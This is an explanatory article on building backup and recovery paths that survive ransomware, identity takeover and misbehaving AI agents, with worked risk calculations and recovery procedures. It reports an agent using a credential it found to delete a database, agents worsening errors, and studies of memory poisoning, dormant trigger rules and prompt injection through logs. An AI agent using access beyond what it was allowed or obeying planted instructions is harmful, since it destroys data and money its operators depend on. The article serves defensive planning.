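The squared term treats the remaining failures as unrelated, which is reasonable for broken disks. But an attacker who has taken over production looks for the backups, because a victim that can restore its data has less reason to pay. The Storm-0501 intruders, for example, targeted the backups as well as the original data.

Suppose attackers account for 2 of the 5 percentage points and destroy the backups in half of those cases, by finding a separate password or tricking a member of staff. That alone gives a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing both, four times the 0.25 per cent that the model predicts for systems with nothing in common.

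An attacker can also raise b after getting in. The fraction describes how the company set up its accounts, and a Global Administrator can change that setup by giving a new account access to the backup console. Backups that were independent before the break-in may lose that independence within days. An intruder can also shorten the retention period, then wait until only backups from after the break-in remain.

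An AI agent can produce a similar pattern without being hostile. The agent in the PocketOS case used a credential it happened to find, much as an intruder would. Abdelwahab adds that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, and sometimes does more damage while trying to repair the first error. He offers no figures, and Railway had an interest in drawing attention to the agent's behaviour. But an agent that has deleted a database could try to restore it, choose the wrong target and overwrite the only good copy.

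### Is a separate system really safer?

Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping backups behind the ordinary sign-in. Their monitoring may not cover separate accounts, whose passwords often go unchanged and may still be known to people who have left. A neglected backup system could well be easier to break into than one that the identity provider protects.

By the formula, if p is 5 per cent and half the risk is shared, the chance of losing both production and the backups is about 2.6 per cent. Backups that share nothing with production could have a yearly chance of loss as high as 51 per cent before the company was worse off, since 0.05 × 0.51 is also about 2.6 per cent. Separate accounts can therefore be considerably less secure than the company's best and still reduce the risk of losing everything, as long as an intruder in production has no particular advantage in attacking them.

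That calculation covers only the loss of data. A backup is also a complete copy of the company's secrets, and restoring the data can't undo the harm if someone steals them. A separate backup system with weak sign-in might therefore reduce the risk of destruction but increase the risk of theft.

Complete separation is also impossible in practice. The same few people usually run both systems, the same supplier may have written the software for both, and both may need the same building or internet connection. Facebook's emergency network, for example, was not completely separate from its main one. A company can still reduce b, starting with the causes that an intruder or an agent could trigger with a single account.

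## How is a recovery path built that works when identity and automation are compromised?

A recovery path is the chain of copies, accounts, instructions and machines that takes a company from destroyed systems back to working ones. To keep the path out of reach of any single production account, the manufacturer needs six pieces, each of which survives a different loss:

| Piece | What the company can lose and still recover | What can still defeat it |
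|---|---|---|
| Immutable copies | Any administrator's account that can reach the backups | A lost encryption key, or an intrusion older than the copies |
| Separate recovery account | The production identity provider | Takeover of the recovery account |
| Restores approved by several people | The account that owns the copies | Approvers whom nobody can reach |
| Emergency access accounts | Normal sign-in, including staff phones | An intruder who already controls the directory |
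| Offline instructions | Every system behind the company's sign-in page | Instructions that are out of date |
| Isolated recovery environment | Confidence that the copies are clean | A hidden change that no check detects |

### Copies that nobody can delete

AWS's reference design for ransomware recovery stores backups in a "logically air-gapped vault". Until a backup's retention period ends, nobody can delete it or shorten that period, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. The backups are stored in accounts that AWS owns, so a customer's administrator cannot bypass the lock by deleting the underlying storage. An administrator with enough authority can remove some other kinds of lock, and the Storm-0501 group removed several this way. A company should find out who can remove its lock before relying on it.

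The lock protects only copies already in the vault, so an intruder could switch off the nightly backup and wait for the old copies to expire. In *Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks*, McWhirt, Dhake and colleagues (2026) at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, therefore recommend alerts for any change to backup schedules or retention. The encryption key should also be kept in a key service that production administrators cannot control.

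Immutable backups can conflict with a duty to delete data. If a customer asks the manufacturer to erase her data, staff can remove the live record at once but must wait for the locked copies to expire. They can keep a separate list of erasures and reapply it after every restore, before anyone uses the data. This doesn't remove the record from the copies, so the company still needs legal advice on how long it may keep them. It could instead encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request. But anyone who could destroy all the keys could make the backups unreadable, and the lock was meant to prevent that kind of loss.

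Backups also cannot undo a data leak or reverse a payment. To guard against those losses, the company depends on the earlier limits on what an agent can read and whom it can pay.

### How long the copies should last

Suppose the company makes one copy a day, keeps each for R days, and discovers an intrusion D days after it began. The number of copies from before the intrusion is roughly

max(0, R − D)

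If an intrusion goes unnoticed for 21 days and daily backups are kept for only 14, every surviving backup dates from after the break-in. Keeping backups for 35 days would leave about 14 clean ones.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an idea of realistic values for D. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days.

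| Copies last | Clean copies after 14 days unnoticed | After 21 days | After 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 days | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| 182 days | 168 | 161 | 60 |

With 14-day retention, a company would have had no clean copy in about half of these cases. The table slightly overstates the number of clean copies, because copies keep expiring while staff investigate. If they take six days to work out when the 21-day intrusion began, the number of clean copies falls from 14 to eight. On the first day, staff should therefore extend the retention of the oldest copies or duplicate them.

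The company could extend retention without keeping a copy for every day. If it kept daily copies for 35 days and weekly ones for 26 weeks, it would store about 56 copies instead of 182, and about nine clean ones would remain after 122 days. The newest clean copy would be four months old, so staff would have to check later orders and invoices and re-enter them separately.

A company has to keep its logs as long as its backup copies, because staff use the logs to work out when an intrusion began. Kutscher describes malware called BRICKSTORM that stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days could not date the start of such an intrusion, so it could not tell which copies are clean.

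### A recovery account with its own sign-in

AWS's reference design divides the work between three kinds of account:

- Production accounts run the company's systems. After a confirmed attack, the company isolates them for investigation and rebuilds elsewhere.
- The recovery account owns the vault and controls who may share or restore the copies. Staff use it for nothing except backups.
- The isolated recovery environment is a separate account where staff restore copies, check them and build the new production systems. It has no network connection to production, and neither account accepts the other's identities.

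An intruder who controls a production account cannot change the vault's settings. However, AWS's diagram shows all three accounts in one organisation, a group of accounts under a common management account. The organisation's policies restrict the recovery account, so an intruder in the management account could threaten the whole design. In a separate post about ransomware, AWS says that an attacker with root access to the backup or management account would not endanger the copies, but that the customer would need AWS Support to regain access. PocketOS similarly had to wait for its supplier's staff.

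A second organisation avoids this common parent, and AWS recommends using one to approve restores. McWhirt and colleagues also recommend putting the recovery environment in its own tenant or subscription, with an independent identity system and administrator accounts that share nothing with production. The same people can run both environments if they use different credentials and a different computer for each.

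Separate accounts can escape the central security team's monitoring, so few accounts should be separate. Kutscher recommends that companies route all their cloud applications through a central identity provider but separate backups from the corporate directory. That leaves a handful of recovery accounts to watch, and since nobody should use them day to day, every sign-in can trigger an alarm. The recovery account can also send its logs to the central team without giving that team's tools any control over the backups.

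### Restores that several people approve

An attacker could steal the company's data by restoring a copy. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a process that prevents one person from doing this alone and still works if the company loses the account that owns the vault:

1. An administrator creates the second organisation, with its own sign-in service, and appoints a team of approvers there.
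2. The administrator shares the team with the vault's owner account and with a recovery account. The owner then attaches the team to the vault.
3. In an emergency, the recovery account requests access. The approvers receive an email and vote in a web portal.
4. Once enough of them approve, the recovery account gets an access point that shows the vault's contents. It holds no data that anyone could change or delete, and staff use it to restore the copies.

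An intruder in the owner account cannot simply detach the team, because that also requires the team's approval.

This process also has dependencies. The emails must go to addresses that work when the company's mail is down. Approval teams exist only in AWS's Northern Virginia region, so a fault there could delay a restore in another region.

The company has to balance security against the risk that too few approvers can be reached. Suppose each approver has an independent 80 per cent chance of being reachable at night. The chance of reaching enough approvers is 33 per cent if all five members of a team must approve, but 94 per cent if any three are enough.

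### Emergency access accounts

An emergency access account, also called a break-glass account, is an administrator account that staff use only when normal sign-in fails. Microsoft lists several situations that call for one, including an identity provider outage and a phone network failure that stops sign-in codes from arriving. Approval rules can also cause a lockout if every administrator needs approval to activate a role and all the possible approvers are inactive.

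For Entra ID, Microsoft recommends the following set-up:

- Create at least two accounts that exist only in the cloud, so that a failure of the local directory does not affect them.
- Give them the Global Administrator role permanently, so that nobody has to approve its activation.
- Protect them with hardware security keys or certificates, and use a different sign-in method from the one other administrators use.
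- Keep the keys in fireproof safes in separate places, and use them only on a designated secure computer.
- Exclude the accounts from sign-in rules that could block them in an emergency.
- Send an alert for every sign-in, and review each use afterwards.
- Test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever relevant staff change.

An agent that disables accounts nobody has used for 90 days could disable these accounts, which the company needs in an emergency. Microsoft says their credentials must be exempt from automated clean-up. An exemption in the agent's instructions is weak protection, so the company should deny agents and scripts every permission that could change the accounts, their keys or the group that exempts them from sign-in rules. Anyone who can edit that group could also add an intruder's account to it.

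Emergency accounts are obvious targets because they have full control and fewer sign-in rules. According to Practical 365, earlier guidance for Entra also exempted them from two-factor authentication, which would leave an account much like the one Storm-0501 used to take over a tenant. Emergency accounts must now use a second factor. A remote attacker would have to get around a hardware key and would set off an alert, but an insider who can open the safe is still a risk. For most companies, that risk is easier to manage than having no way to sign in.

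The rule change also shows why emergency accounts need testing. Optiv, a security consultancy, warned clients that these accounts might stop working unless the clients added an accepted second factor.

These accounts help most when sign-in fails. They are less reliable during a takeover, because an intruder who is already a Global Administrator can delete them. Microsoft keeps deleted users for 30 days, and a company can require a hardware key or a secure workstation for permanent deletion, but the intruder may be able to weaken this rule first. The recovery organisation therefore needs its own emergency accounts, which nobody in the production directory can change.

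### Instructions that work without a computer

In the earlier example, the administrator could not find her backup supplier's phone number because it was on the intranet. McWhirt and colleagues recommend a communication channel that does not use the company's identity system, agreements with outside specialists made in advance, and manual procedures for vital work. The manufacturer could keep a printed folder with each set of emergency keys, containing:

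- the order in which to restore systems, and what each one needs before it can start
- phone numbers for staff, approvers and suppliers, with contract numbers
- a list of every agent and automated service, and how to stop each one
- the steps for signing in to the recovery account
- instructions for taking orders and running the factory by hand, as Stryker's sales staff had to do

The folder should contain no passwords, because if it did, a thief would need only the folder to get in. It needs an owner and a date, and staff should replace it whenever a drill reveals a mistake.

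### An isolated recovery environment

A locked copy may still contain the intruder's program or an extra administrator account. An isolated recovery environment is a separate place, with its own accounts, keys and network, where staff rebuild systems and check them before returning them to use. Rye (2025), in *Isolated Recovery Environments*, sets out Mandiant's design, in which data passes through several stages:

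1. A one-way link copies backups from production into a transfer zone. Nothing can travel back along it.
2. Software checks the files against their expected hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. It also scans for malware and compares the files' structure and size with earlier good copies.
3. Copies that pass go into immutable storage, with keys that production cannot use.
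4. In an emergency, staff restore each server into a "yellow" network, where machines cannot communicate with one another. Staff operate them through a console rather than an ordinary remote connection.
5. Once staff have verified a server, it moves to a "green" network, where the rebuilt directory and core systems run.

Administrators can reach the environment only from a dedicated workstation inside it. The environment's logs use hash chaining, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before, so changing an old entry makes the later hashes wrong. An intruder who could rewrite the entire log could recalculate the hashes, so Rye also recommends digital signatures made with offline keys.

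Mandiant's design stores the copies inside the recovery environment, while AWS's design keeps them in the recovery account and restores them into the environment for testing. The AWS design adds a boundary between an infected restore and the controls over the copies. Mandiant's design depends less on a single cloud provider because a company can build it on its own premises.

A successful restore shows only that a copy is readable. AWS notes that malware scans can miss changes to legitimate code, settings or data. Its design adds database consistency checks, comparisons with known good settings, and a review of identity changes in the logs. The consistency checks would still miss a few false payments made by an agent through the normal system, because those payments would leave the database consistent.

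### The order of work

When the manufacturer discovers that an intruder has taken over its identity provider and may control its agents, staff should work in this order.

1. **Stop agents and automation.** This includes the schedulers, pipelines and management tools that could start the agents again. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents that use tools, recommends blocking their outbound traffic, freezing their queues and taking snapshots of the environments they run in. Freezing the queues stops orders that an agent has already submitted. Snapshots preserve evidence, because an agent's working memory may disappear when it shuts down.
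2. **Revoke their tokens.** Staff also end people's open sessions and withdraw long-lived keys. If an agent's token still worked, whoever controlled the agent could undo repairs as fast as staff made them.
3. **Rebuild and check the directory.** Everything restored later will trust it. Staff look for new administrators, added sign-in methods, credentials on program and agent identities, and changes to the approver groups. New passwords are not enough, since Kutscher reports that attackers have used badly configured certificate services to create administrator accounts that survive password changes.
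4. **Restore data.** Staff use only copies that predate the intrusion and have passed the checks, and several people approve the restore.
5. **Reconnect automation last, with new credentials.** Each agent starts with read access, and staff watch it before they allow it to change anything.

Some of this can happen in parallel. In AWS's workflow, one team works out when the intrusion happened while others test copies and rebuild servers. Only the data has to wait for approval.

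AWS summarises its approach to recovery as "Infrastructure is code. Data is backup. Credentials are new." Staff rebuild servers and permissions from reviewed templates, restore business records from backups, and replace any secret that may have leaked. AWS acknowledges that this assumes the attacker did not reach the templates, which is a weaker assumption where agents write code. If a hijacked agent could change the templates for 21 days, staff need a version from before that period, even if a person approved the changes made since then.

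Directories need particularly careful preparation. Microsoft's backup service for Entra, which is in preview, makes a daily copy that no administrator can delete, and it also covers agent identities. But it keeps only five days of copies, so after a 21-day intrusion all of them would contain the intruder's changes. It also cannot re-create permanently deleted objects. Its comparison reports can help staff find recent changes, but the company needs another source for older records. For on-premises directories, McWhirt and colleagues advise keeping separate offline backups. They also advise setting a known recovery password on each domain controller, the server that runs the directory, because a restore requires it.

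Stopping all automation also stops the tools that isolate infected laptops, so the company should decide in advance which few defences may keep running and give them accounts that do not depend on the production identity provider. The restore scripts also need to run, so the recovery environment should hold a reviewed copy.

### Restoring an agent

An agent can bring a compromise back into a clean environment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents share a memory record or an add-on containing a dormant rule. Months later, the wording of a routine email activates the rule, and agents with enough authority delete code, stored files and backups. Deleting the email leaves the rule in memory, and replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete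 sequence up to 5 August 2026, although researchers and incident reports have shown its parts separately.

Restoring an agent therefore means deciding what to do with each of its parts:

| Part | How it can carry the compromise back | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Someone altered a copy that the company runs itself | Reinstall a verified version |
| Instructions | An intruder added or changed a line | Rebuild from a reviewed version older than the intrusion |
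| Memory | A false rule looks like past experience | Start empty, or use a checked copy from before the intrusion |
| Tools and their settings | An extra tool, or a changed destination for data | Reinstall from an approved list |
| Saved sessions | The agent resumes a harmful or half-finished task | Keep as evidence, and start new ones |
| Stored secrets | The intruder may hold copies | Issue new ones with narrower permissions |

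Memory is the hardest part to clean selectively. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases of poisoned memory on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one example, an agent reads a supplier's document with payment instructions valid until 30 June, stores the instructions without the date, and later sends money to an obsolete account.

After poisoning a memory, the researchers asked the agent to repair it without saying which entry was bad. On average across the 24 combinations, the agent removed the harmful rule in 86.3 per cent of cases, but it removed the rule and kept all the required good memories in only 56.1 per cent. Results for individual combinations ranged from 21 to 93 per cent. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, and a security team that knew which rule to look for would probably do better. Still, the harmful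 rule survived in about one case in seven. After a serious compromise, losing useful memories is usually the smaller problem, so starting with an empty memory is safer than asking the agent to clean its own.

Deleting the bad entry may also leave material the agent derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues with agents that build new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends isolating the affected material and recording where it spread before deleting anything. Staff should then test whether the original trigger still works through a copy.

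Restoring a saved session can also make an agent repeat an action that it cannot undo. *ACRFence* (2026) tested what happens when an agent crashes after such an action and its software restores an earlier state. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restore, and in none of ten trials without one. It had no record of having acted, so it could send a payment again under a new reference number. A restore can also bring back a single-use authorisation that has already been used. In the paper's example, a malicious employee gets approval to delete one customer's data, restores the agent, and uses the same authorisation to delete another customer's data.

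Restoring only some of an agent's parts can undo a security check. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that scans and cleans a code project. A restore then brings back the project as it was before cleaning but keeps the agent's record that the project is safe, so the agent may release the malicious version as verified. Before an agent resumes work, staff should compare its state with records it does not control, such as the bank's list of payments, and repeat any security checks.

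Researchers have studied how to prevent attacks on agents far more than how to recover from them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of malicious attacks on agents, counted 452 separate safeguards in the literature, and only two dealt with recovery.

### What an AI agent may do during recovery

An agent can save time when staff have millions of log entries and dozens of copies to examine. It may read logs to suggest when the intrusion began, compare the settings in two copies, and draft the next steps for a person to check. It should be newly built, with its own identity in the recovery organisation and read-only permission. Staff should not use the agents they have just stopped for this work, because those agents are themselves under investigation.

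The logs may contain text that the attacker wrote, and prompt injection can work there as well as in an email. A hijacked agent could recommend a copy that contains the attacker's account. Staff should check the date and copy the agent suggests against the original log entries.

The agent should have no right to delete copies or shorten their retention, because a mistake could then destroy the company's last chance to recover. It should also have no right to approve restores, since it would then replace one of the people whose independent judgement the process depends on. Recovery must also work without the agent, because the isolated environment may have no route to the outside service that runs the model.

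### What restore tests can show

Rye reports that many organisations discover in their first exercise that their instructions are out of date or their backups are incomplete. His account shows that Mandiant is familiar with the problem, but he gives no figures on how common it is. He suggests exercises every three or six months, and AWS offers automatic restore tests that can run more often.

A run of successful recovery tests is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a company restores one randomly chosen system a month and all twelve attempts in a year succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The company would need 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5 per cent. Automatic tests can easily reach this number, but they mostly check whether backup copies are readable.

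Testing the pieces separately can also make the recovery path seem more reliable than it is. If each of the six pieces works 95 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all six work together only about 74 per cent of the time. Staff should sometimes test the whole path, starting with a new laptop, the printed folder and a hardware key, and treating the identity provider, company email and every agent as unavailable. They should record how long each step takes, how much data they lose, and every point at which somebody had to use a production account. They should remove those dependencies on production accounts before the next test.

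### A minimum version for small firms

A firm with fifteen employees cannot run a second organisation with its own approvers and a permanent recovery network. It can still get much of the protection from a few inexpensive measures:

- two emergency access accounts, with hardware keys kept in two different buildings
- a nightly immutable copy that lasts at least 35 days, in a separate account whose password is not in the firm's usual password manager
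- a printed sheet with phone numbers, contract numbers, the order of recovery and the way to switch off every agent
- a rule that no agent or script can sign in to the backup account, except for one backup program that can add copies but not delete them
- a test restore twice a year into a new, empty cloud account, which takes the place of a permanent isolated environment

Microsoft recommends emergency access accounts even to non-profits, because losing administrative access can interrupt essential services. The owner and an outside accountant could each hold one of the keys, so the firm does not depend on one person.

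With these measures, the firm could recover from a stolen administrator account or an agent that deletes everything it can reach. It would recover more slowly than the manufacturer, and with fewer checks on whether its copies are clean. An intruder who stayed hidden for more than 35 days could still leave it without a clean copy, so it should also keep one copy from each month for longer than that.
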